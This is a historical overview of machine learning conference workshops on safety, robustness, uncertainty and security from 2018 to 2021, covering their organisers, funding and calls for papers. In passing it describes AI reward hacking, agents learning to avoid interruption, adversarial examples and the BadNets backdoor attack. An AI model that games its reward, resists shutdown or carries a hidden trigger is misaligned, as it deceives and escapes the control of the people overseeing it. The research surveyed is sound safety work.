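# Workshops on robustness, uncertainty and safe reinforcement learning at machine learning conferences, 2018–2021

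## What was a conference workshop, and how had safety appeared there before 2018?

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and three of these are the most influential. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, or NIPS until 2018) has met every December since 1987. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) meets in summer, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which began in 2013, meets in spring. Each has a main programme of refereed papers and a day or two of workshops. Volunteer researchers propose and run these workshops, which are one-day meetings on a single topic.

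Between 2018 and 2021, research on making learned systems safe appeared at these conferences mostly in workshops. Some had the word "safe" in their titles. Others, like the Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning workshop (UDL), which ICML hosted in 2019, 2020 and 2021, dealt with whether a model still works when its inputs change or when somebody tampers with them. Much of this work treated safety as a kind of reliability. The workshops of 2016 and 2017 are relevant to whether this approach left something out.

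### How a workshop came about

A workshop began as a short proposal. For its 2019 conference, ICML asked for two pages covering the topic, a rough timetable, the speakers and whether they had confirmed, the organisers' experience and any earlier editions. A committee of 19 researchers reviewed the proposals against nine criteria. The first was fit with the rest of the conference, and others included novelty and room for contributed work and open discussion. If a proposal was accepted, its organisers put out a call for papers, chose among the submissions and ran the workshop. ICML gave them four free registrations but no money for speakers' travel, so some organisers looked for outside sponsors.

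NeurIPS received 114 workshop proposals in 2018 and had space for 39. Two members of a nine-person committee scored each proposal, and the committee then spent most of its four hours of meetings on those in the middle of the ranking. When several strong proposals covered the same area, it usually accepted the best and encouraged those organisers to team up with the others. A workshop's history counted for little in the decision. The chairs wanted workshops to be "a cradle for emerging topics and people", and they thought it a success when a series left to become its own conference, as the one on fairness had. Competition has not eased since, and NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 477 proposals.

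Organisers had to win a place each year from a committee of general machine learning researchers, who scored proposals on fit and likely interest. They therefore had a practical reason to describe safety in terms the wider field already used, whatever they themselves thought the important problems were. This is only an inference from the rules, since the proposals and the reviewers' comments are not public.

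ICLR adopted workshops late. Its 2019 call for proposals presented them as new, and Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, explained that the conference had previously had a single track for workshop papers. ICLR listed ten workshops for that first year, including one on safe machine learning that Viktoriya Krakovna co-organised, and expected about fifteen in 2020.

### What a four-page paper was worth

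UDL's submission rules were typical. The workshop's *Call for Papers* (2020) asked for up to four pages, not counting references and appendices. Reviewers judged each paper on its technical content, and every accepted author got a poster and a short talk. The workshop was "non-archival", meaning that it had no official proceedings. Accepted papers went up on its website but did not count as formal publications.

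Machine learning conferences refuse papers that have already appeared elsewhere, but in 2019 ICML made an exception for work shown at workshops without proceedings. A doctoral student could therefore present a promising first experiment at a workshop in June, get criticism, and still submit a longer version to a main conference later.

UDL also accepted papers that were under review or had recently appeared elsewhere, provided that authors declared the overlap. NeurIPS, by contrast, told organisers in its 2019 guidance that workshops should discuss work in progress and should not include work already published at machine learning conferences. A list of accepted papers therefore means something slightly different at the two conferences, and acceptance at either does not show that a result held up. The lists are a fairly good record of what people were working on and what they thought an audience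 interested in safety or robustness would want to see.

### The terms the organisers took for granted

A model's training inputs come from a probability distribution p₀, the training distribution, and the inputs it later meets come from p₁, the test distribution. *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning* (Liang, Steinhardt and Khani, 2017) describes classic statistical learning theory as assuming that p₀ = p₁. Under that assumption, a low error rate on fresh examples from the same source is good evidence of a low error rate in use. Without it, most of that evidence is lost, because the measured error is an estimate of the error under p₀ and by itself puts no limit on the error under p₁. Researchers call the difference between the two distributions distribution shift. Some of the theory assumes only that p₀ and p₁ are close, but they may be far apart for a car that trained in California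 and now drives through snow.

The call for the first UDL, by Li, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2019), in *ICML 2019 Workshop*, gives a simple example. A network trained to classify handwritten digits can only answer with a digit, so it will label a picture of a cat as one, and it may do so with high confidence. The wrong label is unavoidable, but the high confidence is a separate failure, because a person or another program might act on it.

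Shift can also be deliberate. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make the model get it wrong, often by a change too small for a person to notice. An attacker with access to the network can work out how each pixel of an image affects the score of the wrong answer, then change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that score. Each change is tiny, but the effects of thousands of them add up.

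In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error rather than from examples. It takes actions, receives a number called the reward that depends on the results, and learns to act so that the total reward over time is high. The designer chooses the reward, which is nearly always a stand-in for what the designer wants. In a boat-racing game, for example, points might stand in for winning the race, and an agent that finds a way to collect points without finishing will do that. Value alignment is the problem of making a system pursue what its users or society want rather than a faulty stand-in for it. Making an agent reliable does not solve this problem, because it can reliably maximise the wrong reward in every environment.

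### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Before 2016, safety came up at these conferences more as a subject for debate than for experiments. *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015) describes a NIPS 2015 symposium called Algorithms Among Us, which held panels on near-term impacts, how far off general AI was, and research priorities. Andrew Ng of Baidu compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, though he also thought somebody should be doing long-term safety research. Shane Legg of DeepMind recommended work on keeping an AI's goals stable, interrupting it and containing it, but few people in the audience could have run experiments on these topics.

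The paper that did most to change this was by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, confined themselves to accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from a machine learning system when its designers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process or make other errors of implementation. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

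- **Avoiding negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean, and nothing in its objective mentions vases.
- **Avoiding reward hacking.** The robot gets reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and put aside stray phones, but it cannot ask the owners about every object it finds.
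- **Safe exploration.** Trying out mopping strategies is fine. Trying a wet mop in an electrical outlet is not.
- **Robustness to distributional shift.** Habits the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The five problems are grouped by where things went wrong. In the first two, the designer wrote down the wrong objective, so even perfect learning from infinite data would end badly. In the third, the designer can recognise good behaviour, but checking for it frequently is impractical. In the last two, the objective is right, but poor data, a weak model or a dangerous experiment can make learning go wrong.

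The side-effects problem shows what "concrete" meant in practice. Suppose the designer penalises the robot for changing its surroundings, using the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state sᵢ and an initial state s₀. The robot will then avoid breaking the vase, but it will also resist every other change, including those that people make. A better baseline is the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box, because suddenly stopping is not a passive act. The penalty also depends on how the state is described, since a spinning fan can be described as constantly changing or as not changing at all. Amodei and colleagues offered these ideas as preliminary and suggested experiments.

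"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" openly set aside the more dramatic scenarios as a choice of method. Public discussion had dwelt on superintelligent agents with misspecified objectives, and the paper argued that accidents could be discussed productively, and with less speculation, without such scenarios. It still devoted two of its five problems to wrong objectives, and it said the same problems were likely to matter more as systems became more capable.

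"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also noted that much more earlier work existed on safe exploration and distributional shift than on side effects and reward hacking, where the paper was mostly trying to define the problem. Anyone who opened a workshop to all five of the paper's problems could expect more submissions on safe exploration and distributional shift, because more people already knew how to do that work.

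### Reliability and alignment at the workshops of 2016 and 2017

Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford and one of the six, was also starting a workshop series called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. His call for papers for the first edition, held at ICML in June 2016, had three headings: robustness, adaptation and monitoring (Steinhardt, 2016). Two of the workshop's six organisers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the long-term risks of advanced AI. The other four came from universities.

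A second edition followed in December, one of about fifty workshops in the programme book of NIPS (2016). The abstract on NIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* page opens with the question of when a system that has performed well in the past will continue to do so, and gives four aspects of the problem. Robustness covered adversaries, distributional shift, corrupted data and models whose assumptions are wrong. Awareness meant detecting when conditions had changed or when the system's stated confidence no longer matched how often it was right. Adaptation meant adjusting to new situations or objectives, and monitoring meant letting people keep meaningful track of what the system was doing.

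Steinhardt's second *CfP* (2016), from September, listed five topics. The extra one was value learning, which covered how to learn a value function that balances everything relevant, how a system should act when unsure of that function, and whether the system can be made to reflect its users' values. By December the topic was gone from the abstract, possibly just to shorten it, but researchers submitted work on it anyway. Krakovna's *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (2016) included a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike on an agent that maximises reward while still learning what the reward is, and so has an incentive to influence what it learns. It also included a paper by Smitha Milli and colleagues on the drawbacks of rewarding robots for obedience, and one by Zachary Lipton and colleagues on safe exploration. An RL agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe stops seeing examples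 of it, forgets, and eventually repeats it. Lipton and colleagues proposed a second model that estimates how close each state is to catastrophe.

Krakovna sorted the conference's sessions by two labels then in common use, near-term safety for harms from existing systems and long-term safety for harms from much more capable future ones. She put a symposium on machine learning and the law and a workshop on interpretability under the first, and thought that Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild covered long-term problems too. That workshop's sponsors, which had similar interests, were the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, and two research centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. On its *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* page, CSER counts 29 papers, classes them all as AI safety, and says such workshops are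 meant to embed safety in the wider field. For CSER, at least, a workshop on reliability was a way to bring safety to people who would not have come to one on existential risk.

The series returned to ICML in 2017, where the abstract for *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* now covered only robustness, awareness and adaptation. That December, the organisers' interests split across two workshops on consecutive days at NIPS. In Friday's workshop, *Machine Learning and Computer Security*, Steinhardt, Papernot and colleagues argued that ordinary computer security rests on well-defined attack models and proofs, and that machine learning had neither. They said that there were too many ways to attack a model, that nobody could say exactly where its training data had come from, and that the field lacked formal definitions of "secure". The prize for the best attack paper went to BadNets, an attack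 in which whoever trains a network for a customer hides a trigger in it. The prize for the best defence went to J. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong for a method that proves, for some inputs, that no small alteration can change the model's answer.

Saturday's workshop was on alignment. In *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues named three central challenges in value alignment: learning complex rewards that reflect human preferences, coping with the limited rationality and incomplete information of both machines and their users, and "engineering reliable AI systems". Their examples of the third were robustness to distributional shift, misspecified models and adversarial data. The methods they suggested included adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples, and "KWIK-style" ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a system must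 either answer accurately or report that it does not know.

The call was about value alignment and had reliability as one heading, a reversal of the previous year's call about reliability, which had value learning as one heading. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and David Duvenaud helped to organise both workshops, so the change is unlikely to reflect two groups with rival definitions. The change went beyond wording to the talks themselves. The schedule from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues lists Paul Christiano's talk on learning from human feedback and Leike's on learning reward functions on the same day as a contributed talk on covariate shift, a form of distribution shift in which only the inputs change. Ian Goodfellow spoke about defences against adversarial examples at the security workshop on Friday and about adversarial robustness for aligned AI at this workshop on Saturday.

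It is harder to tell how far any of this reached beyond the people in the room. More than 8,000 people attended the conference that year. One of them, the reinforcement learning researcher David Abel, thought that safety research was starting to mix with the rest of the field. In *NeurIPS 2017*, Abel (2017) wrote that other machine learning researchers had cared about some of the same problems for a while, but perhaps with different motives, methods and even terminology.

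## Which workshops were held, and who ran them?

The eleven workshops below took place between August 2018 and December 2021. Ten were at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. The earliest, Uncertainty in Deep Learning, was at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), a smaller conference on probabilistic methods. Some organisers' employers are missing here because several official listings give only names.

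| Date | Conference | Workshop | Organisers, with affiliations at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August 2018 | UAI | Uncertainty in Deep Learning | Andrew Wilson (Cornell); Balaji Lakshminarayanan (DeepMind); Dustin Tran (Columbia and Google); Matt Hoffman (Google) |
| 7 December 2018 | NeurIPS | Security in Machine Learning | Nicolas Papernot (Google Brain); Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford); Florian Tramèr (Stanford); Matt Fredrikson; Kamalika Chaudhuri |
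| 6 May 2019 | ICLR | Safe Machine Learning: Specification, Robustness, and Assurance | Silvia Chiappa, Viktoriya Krakovna, Jonathan Uesato and Ray Jiang (DeepMind); Adrià Garriga-Alonso (Cambridge); Adrian Weller (Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute); Andrew Trask (Oxford); Christina Heinze-Deml (ETH Zürich) |
| 14 June 2019 | ICML | Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning (UDL) | Sharon Li (Facebook AI); Balaji Lakshminarayanan (DeepMind); Dan Hendrycks (UC Berkeley); Thomas Dietterich (Oregon State); Justin Gilmer (Google Brain) |
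| 14 June 2019 | ICML | Security and Privacy of Machine Learning | Nicolas Papernot (Google Brain); Florian Tramèr and Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford); Bo Li; Dan Boneh; David Evans; Somesh Jha; Percy Liang; Patrick McDaniel; Dawn Song |
| 13 December 2019 | NeurIPS | Safety and Robustness in Decision-making | Yinlam Chow (Google Research); Mohammad Ghavamzadeh (Facebook AI Research); Shie Mannor (Technion); Marek Petrik (New Hampshire); Yisong Yue (Caltech) |
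| 26 April 2020 | ICLR | Towards Trustworthy ML: Rethinking Security and Privacy for ML | Nicolas Papernot and Nicholas Carlini (Google Brain); Florian Tramèr (Stanford); Carmela Troncoso (EPFL); Shibani Santurkar (MIT) |
| July 2020 | ICML | UDL | Balaji Lakshminarayanan and Jasper Snoek (Google Brain); Dan Hendrycks (UC Berkeley); Thomas Dietterich (Oregon State); Sharon Li |
| 7 May 2021 | ICLR | Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems | Xinyun Chen; Tom Goldstein; Bo Li; Ali Shafahi; Dawn Song; Cihang Xie; Ding Zhao |
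| 23 July 2021 | ICML | UDL | Balaji Lakshminarayanan and Jasper Snoek (Google Brain); Dan Hendrycks (UC Berkeley); Sharon Li (Wisconsin–Madison); Silvia Chiappa (DeepMind); Thomas Dietterich (Oregon State); Sebastian Nowozin (Microsoft Research) |
| December 2021 | NeurIPS | Safe and Robust Control of Uncertain Systems | Ashwin Balakrishna, Brijen Thananjeyan and Daniel Brown (UC Berkeley); Sylvia Herbert (UC San Diego); Marek Petrik (New Hampshire); Melanie Zeilinger (ETH Zürich) |

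These workshops were a small part of what the conferences held. The *NIPS 2018 Workshop book* (NeurIPS, 2018) lists 39 workshops. One is on security, but none has "safe", "safety" or "alignment" in its title, although the conference had held a day-long workshop on aligned AI a year earlier. ICML (2019) scheduled 31 workshops over two days in June 2019. The two in the table met at the same time on the Friday, UDL in Hall B and Security and Privacy of Machine Learning in Room 104 B.

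From April 2020, all the workshops in the table met online, including Towards Trustworthy ML, which had been planned for Addis Ababa. In June 2020, Lakshminarayanan (2020) extended the submission deadline for the *ICML 2020 Workshop on Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* by about three weeks, citing "the recent challenging situations".

The eleven workshops had 48 organisers between them, 12 of whom helped run more than one. The organisers belonged roughly to four groups, which worked on uncertainty, security, control and the long-term risks of advanced AI. Only Chiappa organised workshops for two groups.

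### Uncertainty

The uncertainty workshops had close ties to Bayesian deep learning. An ordinary neural network has a single value for each weight (a number adjusted during training), whereas a Bayesian neural network has a range of plausible values for each one. If those values lead to very different answers for the same input, this suggests that the network's prediction is uncertain.

NeurIPS already had an annual workshop on this subject. According to NeurIPS, the organisers described it in 2018 as the conference's second largest workshop over the previous couple of years, with 75 submissions in 2017, almost twice as many as the year before. Wilson helped to run both that workshop and the one that UAI (2018) hosted. Zoubin Ghahramani, another organiser of the NeurIPS workshop, was an invited speaker at UAI. Uncertainty research therefore had a sizeable audience, whether or not people called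 it safety. Some did connect the two, and the programme of *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* includes a talk by the robotics researcher Sergey Levine subtitled "Robustness, Uncertainty, and Safety".

When the workshop moved to ICML in 2019, its title changed to include "Robustness" as well as "Uncertainty", and Lakshminarayanan was the only organiser who stayed. He evidently considered it the same series. His biography on the lecture page *Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning* (Lakshminarayanan, Tran and Snoek) groups the 2018, 2019 and 2020 workshops under the later name.

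Lakshminarayanan, Hendrycks, Li and Dietterich then ran all three ICML editions. Snoek replaced Gilmer in 2020, and Chiappa and Nowozin joined in 2021. Hendrycks was a doctoral student throughout the series, Dietterich was a professor, and Li was about to leave Facebook for her first faculty post when it began.

Every edition from 2018 onwards had at least two organisers from Google Brain (Google's own AI research group) or DeepMind (a London laboratory with the same parent company). ICML (2021) lists seven organisers, four of whom worked for companies. Researchers at the two laboratories were also among the main contributors to this kind of work, so their presence on the committees is not surprising. It did mean that people who worked for AI developers helped to decide which safety problems the workshop would cover.

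### Security

The security workshops continued one that Steinhardt, Papernot and four others had organised at NIPS in 2017. Papernot and Steinhardt organised the 2018 workshop with three new colleagues, according to NeurIPS's *Workshop on Security in Machine Learning*. The 2019 workshop at ICML had twice as many organisers, including everyone from 2017 except Chang Liu.

In 2020 Papernot chaired the ICLR workshop, with Tramèr as co-chair. Bo Li and Song then brought in a mostly new committee for 2021, including Xinyun Chen, who had served on the programme committee listed in the 2017 *Call for Papers*. Papernot organised four workshops in a row, but no one organised all five. ICLR's *Related Workshops* list for a 2023 workshop includes those of 2017, 2019, 2020 and 2021.

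Most of these organisers could also present their work at meetings of security researchers. In October 2018, Papernot gave the keynote at AISec, a workshop at one of the main computer security conferences. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) examines threats to learned systems using Saltzer and Schroeder's standard principles for designing secure computer systems. This approach begins with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker is assumed to know and be able to change, and a defence can be judged only relative to that model. The uncertainty researchers had less need for a threat model because many of the problems that worried them, such as a camera in fog, involved no attacker.

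The organisers of ICLR's 2021 workshop *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems* described it as one of the "first attempts" to bridge the two communities. That seems too strong, because Safe Machine Learning had invited security researchers to the same conference two years earlier. Its organisers listed Catherine Olsson of Google Brain among their invited speakers and panellists, and she was also on a panel at the 2021 workshop. Still, the claim suggests that the two groups of organisers did not know each other's events very well.

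### Control and operations research

*Safety and Robustness in Decision-making* (NeurIPS, 2019) lists two researchers from Google and Facebook and three from universities as its organisers. At the workshop, held in December 2019, many researchers from control theory and operations research met reinforcement learning (RL) researchers. Control theory is the study of how to keep a system such as an aircraft or a robot within limits while it carries out a task. Operations research is the mathematics of planning under constraints, such as deciding how much stock to order before demand is known. Researchers in both fields had dealt with uncertain models and serious mistakes long before deep learning.

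The speakers came from several fields. According to NeurIPS (2019), Dimitar Filev of Ford spoke about combining learned driving policies with hand-written rules. Daniel Kuhn of EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, spoke about distributionally robust optimisation, in which the planner considers every probability distribution within a set distance of the observed data and chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case expected cost. Marco Pavone of Stanford worked backwards from collisions to find the states in which a self-driving car could no longer be sure of avoiding one. Other talks covered fair rankings in search engines and planning decisions over many stages.

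UAI had hosted an earlier workshop on safe RL, called Safety, Risk and Uncertainty in RL, in August 2018, on the same day as Uncertainty in Deep Learning. The safe RL workshop's six organisers were Emma Brunskill of Stanford, Daniel Guo of Carnegie Mellon, and Audrey Durand, Vincent François, Joelle Pineau and Guillaume Rabusseau of McGill. None of them helped to organise either of the NeurIPS workshops on control in the table.

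Marek Petrik is the only person who helped organise both the 2019 and 2021 workshops. He announced the 2021 workshop that August on a mailing list for RL researchers, in *NeurIPS 2021 Workshop on Safe and Robust Control of Uncertain Systems* (Petrik, 2021). NeurIPS's *Safety and Robustness in Decision-making* lists Daniel Brown, another 2021 organiser, as a presenter in 2019. The 2021 committee was closer to robotics and control than the 2019 one, and no one on it worked for a technology company.

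### Advanced AI

Researchers concerned with much more capable future systems led only one of the eleven workshops, Safe Machine Learning. Half of its eight organisers came from DeepMind. Its subtitle divided safety into specification (defining the right purpose), robustness (withstanding disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling the system). Krakovna said one of its main goals was to bring near-term and long-term safety researchers together. About 100 people came.

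The committee included people with standing in other parts of machine learning. Heinze-Deml had helped organise a workshop on causal learning at NeurIPS five months earlier. Weller had worked on one about privacy at the same conference, and in June he helped run another at ICML on learning with a human in the loop. Both could bring in researchers who would probably have ignored a call about superintelligence.

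The organisers recruited 44 reviewers, listed in ICLR (2019). Some worked mainly on alignment, such as Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving of OpenAI, Jan Leike and Tom Everitt of DeepMind, and Rohin Shah of Berkeley. Others worked on adversarial examples, including Carlini and Eric Wong, or on fairness, like Solon Barocas of Cornell. Alignment researchers thus had a say in which papers the workshop accepted, but no control over what others submitted.

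### Neighbouring workshops

Under a slightly broader rule for inclusion, this list could reasonably include Bayesian Deep Learning and the 2019 ICLR workshop on debugging models, whose organisers also wrote of "safety challenges" on the page for ICLR (2019). Cynthia Rudin of Duke spoke at both the debugging workshop and Safe Machine Learning. NeurIPS (2019) held Machine Learning with Guarantees the day after the workshop on decision-making, for researchers who wanted provable limits on a model's error, unfairness or vulnerability to attack.

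Two workshops in 2021 were the most similar to those in the table. *Robust and reliable machine learning in the real world*, held at ICLR, had nine organisers, including Wong and Aditi Raghunathan, and focused on how robustness research could address the changes that systems encounter in use. *A Blessing in Disguise*, held at ICML in July, had twelve organisers and covered the uses and dangers of adversarial machine learning.

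Two broader AI conferences also held AI safety workshops in 2019, SafeAI at AAAI and *AISafety 2019* at IJCAI. Their organisers started from safety engineering, which aims to prevent accidents in machinery, aircraft and other technical systems, and asked how it would have to change for systems that learn.

### People who moved between the groups

Steinhardt helped with both security and alignment workshops in 2017. In 2018 and 2019 he organised only the security workshops, but he also reviewed papers for Safe Machine Learning. As in 2017, Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain spoke to different audiences. CSER (2019) lists his talk "Adversarial Robustness for AI Safety" at SafeAI in January 2019, and he spoke at Safe Machine Learning in May.

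Hendrycks was probably involved in the widest range of workshops by 2021. Besides the three UDL workshops, he served on the programme committee of ICLR's *Towards Trustworthy ML* (2020) and co-organised *A Blessing in Disguise*. He was also first author of a paper on moral scenarios for RL agents at the ICLR security and safety workshop. His co-authors included Bo Li and Song, two of that workshop's organisers.

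Others took part in workshops they had not organised. On 7 May 2021, Raghunathan left her own ICLR workshop on reliability to speak at the one on security and safety, while Bo Li, who helped to run the security workshop, spoke at the one on reliability. Their talks overlapped. The programme in ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* lists Chaudhuri, an organiser of the 2018 security workshop, on the 2021 UDL panel with Dietterich and Yarin Gal, an organiser of Bayesian Deep Learning. Krakovna presented at the 2019 workshop on decision-making.

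The groups met mostly as speakers, reviewers and co-authors. They had almost no organisers in common, and it was the organisers who chose the topics in the call for papers. A name shared between workshops is also weak evidence of shared aims. Somebody might review for Safe Machine Learning out of concern about advanced AI, or because an organiser asked for help with papers on adversarial examples.

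### Who paid

Google and DeepMind paid for travel awards at the first UDL, according to the workshop's site for ICML (2019), much as Google, Microsoft Ventures, Uber and Qualcomm had done for Bayesian Deep Learning. Under its programme on risks from advanced AI, Open Philanthropy gave $3,500 for best-paper awards at Towards Trustworthy ML in 2020 and $3,000 to Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems in 2021. The second grant covered prizes of $1,000 and $500 and free conference registration for 25 people, according to ICLR (2021). The grants show that a funder worried about advanced AI thought work on security and adversarial examples was relevant, but not that its money changed the research. Open Philanthropy dates the 2020 grant to May, after the workshop was over, although it may have promised the money earlier. The 2021 *Call for Papers* advertised the prizes in advance and listed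 "Futuristic concerns about AI safety" as the last of seven topics, but the organisers may have wanted that topic anyway. They gave the main prize to a paper on federated learning, which trains models across many devices without collecting the data in one place. The organisers' time was probably worth far more than either grant, and their universities and companies paid for most of it.

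## What did the calls name as safety, and what did authors send?

The call for papers for Safe Machine Learning, a workshop at ICLR in May 2019, described what safety included more fully than the other calls did. The organisers divided the subject into specification, robustness and assurance, following *Building safe artificial intelligence*, a post that Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues had published on DeepMind's safety research blog in September 2018. Specification concerns a system's purpose, and robustness concerns its resistance to disturbances. According to the abstract on ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* page, assurance includes understanding what the system does, as well as monitoring and controlling it, before and during its operation.

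Suppose a company trains a warehouse robot by rewarding it for every box it moves. If the robot throws the boxes because that is quicker, the specification was wrong. If it carries them properly but drops them when the floor is wet, it lacks robustness. Assurance is about whether anybody would notice either failure and could then stop the robot. The three parts depend on one another. For example, the organisers wanted interpretability research that could show whether a system was working as intended even without a formal specification, so assurance was partly a way to catch failures of the other two.

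Later users of the division defined its categories slightly differently. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines assurance as human operators being able to analyse and understand a system easily, which leaves out controlling it. CSET defines specification as making a system's behaviour match its designer's intentions. The ICLR organisers put fairness under specification, but fairness fits CSET's definition badly, because a hiring system that reproduces an employer's old prejudices might be doing what its designer intended.

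The organisers listed eleven topics:

| Part | Topic | What the organisers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Reward hacking | Systems that do not exploit a gap between the reward as written and the reward as intended, or ways to find such gaps |
| Specification | Side effects | Incentives to avoid needless disruption that work across tasks and create no bad incentives of their own |
| Specification | Fairness | Ways to keep historical prejudice, existing inequality and biased sampling out of a system's decisions |
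| Robustness | Adaptation | Systems that detect changes in their surroundings, adjust to them, and act sensibly in radically new situations |
| Robustness | Verification | Ways to check meaningful properties of a system that still work at large scale |
| Robustness | Worst-case robustness | Systems that never perform extremely badly, or a limit on how likely that is |
| Robustness | Safe exploration | RL algorithms that never fail catastrophically, even during training |
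| Assurance | Interpretability | Ways to tell before large-scale use whether a system works as intended |
| Assurance | Monitoring | Tools for finding and fixing faults in large running systems |
| Assurance | Privacy | Systems that do not reveal sensitive information about people in the training data |
| Assurance | Interruptibility | Safe behaviour when a person may shut the system down, since an agent can learn to avoid interruptions that cost it reward |

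Four of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reappear here. Side effects and reward hacking are listed under specification, and safe exploration and distribution shift (as "adaptation") under robustness. Scalable oversight is not listed separately, but Krakovna added preference learning, a related topic, in her later description of the specification part. None of the assurance topics was among the paper's five problems.

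Fairness and privacy were already problems for systems in use, whereas interruptibility mattered mainly for agents more capable than those of 2019. The organisers listed them together because they considered current algorithms brittle, opaque, biased and often optimised for the wrong objective, and expected many of these faults to get worse as systems became more advanced. One of their stated aims was to persuade people at ICLR that "positive impact does not come for free".

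The list does not mention adversarial examples by name. They belong most naturally under worst-case robustness, one topic of the eleven.

### From "reliably predict" to "safely deployed"

The organisers of the *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning Workshop* (UDL) did not define safety, and they did not use the word in their first two calls. Their 2019 call on the ICML site began with the growing interest in making deep networks robust for real-world applications. They wrote that researchers needed a better technical understanding of several areas for models to "reliably predict" in an open environment. The abstract on ICML's 2020 page for the workshop has the same phrase. In 2021 the organisers rewrote the sentence to say that this understanding was needed for models to be "safely deployed in open environments".

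The areas changed less. In 2019 there were four: learning algorithms that cope with changes in their inputs, estimates of a network's confidence, robustness to inputs corrupted by an attacker or otherwise, and applications. In 2020 the organisers added benchmarks for testing models under distribution shift and specified kinds of shift, such as data from a later date, another place or different hardware. In 2021 they added causal mechanisms, reasoning that a model that has learned what causes what should cope better when conditions change.

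In the 2020 *Call for Papers*, the organisers dropped "Security", which had been a separate topic in 2019, and asked instead for work connecting adversarial robustness with performance on unfamiliar data. All three calls used the example of the digit classifier and the cat, and named self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis as uses that needed trustworthy confidence estimates.

A researcher could therefore have sent a paper on calibration to any of the three workshops. None of the three lists includes anything on choosing the right objective. By 2021 the organisers described work such as calibration as necessary for safe deployment, but they did not claim it was sufficient. Chiappa, who had come to the UDL committee from Safe Machine Learning, may have influenced the new wording, though this is a guess.

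### Attackers in the security calls

The organisers of the security workshops wrote mostly about vulnerabilities and threats. On their 2018 NeurIPS page, they observed that researchers had designed machine learning algorithms for benign environments in which training and test data match, an assumption that attackers can violate. They said researchers poorly understood the resulting vulnerabilities partly because reliable confidence estimates were lacking, a problem that uncertainty researchers were also working on. They also complained that most work covered only a few applications and threat models.

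The organisers' emphasis changed over the next two years. The organisers of ICML's 2019 Workshop on the Security and Privacy of Machine Learning wanted consensus on a rigorous framework for describing adversarial attacks. In 2020 the organisers of Towards Trustworthy ML at ICLR told authors that much of the field's work was on well-defined problems that were mathematically convenient but hard to relate to threats against real systems. Papernot and Tramèr were on both committees, so this was partly self-criticism. The organisers also asked for work on the fair and ethical use of data, which brought their workshop closer to the fairness and privacy topics at Safe Machine Learning.

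The 2021 organisers explicitly distinguished security from safety in their abstract for ICLR. They wrote that security researchers study worst-case attacks and defences against them, while safety researchers study constraints that a system must satisfy, such as a self-driving car not hitting pedestrians. This meaning of safety is much narrower than the one at Safe Machine Learning, because the constraint is given in advance and the question is whether the system obeys it. In their broader *Call for Papers*, the organisers also invited work on explainable AI and on "AI safety for real-world deployment".

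### Baselines and forbidden situations

The *Call for Papers* for the 2019 NeurIPS workshop on decision-making was more precise. It distinguished two ways in which a policy, the rule by which an RL agent chooses its actions, might be safe. A policy might be safe with respect to a baseline, meaning that it reaches a certain level of performance, such as that of the policy already in use, or safe with respect to undesirable situations, meaning that it avoids them. In either case, the agent has to do this without an accurate model of its environment.

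A policy can be safe in one sense and not in the other. A program that recommends drug doses could do better than current practice on average and still recommend a fatal dose for a few patients. A driving policy that never moves the car avoids every collision, but it is less useful than the policy it replaced.

The same organisers called robustness "an overused term with too many different meanings" and asked how to measure it. They also thought existing robust methods gave up too much performance, because such methods are often designed for the worst case and are overly cautious the rest of the time. Another topic was off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well a new one would perform. It matters for safety because a hospital, for example, cannot try out a bad treatment policy to see how bad it is.

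Some talks went further than the call. According to the abstracts on the NeurIPS workshop site, Scott Niekum of the University of Texas spoke about safe imitation learning, in which a robot learns from demonstrations without knowing what reward the demonstrator was pursuing. Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard described having human experts help evaluate policies when the data alone could not show which was best. A speaker from the Technion presented a robot that shows a person its plan as a sequence of imagined images before it acts. In the ICLR organisers' terms, Niekum's subject was partly specification, and the other two were close to assurance.

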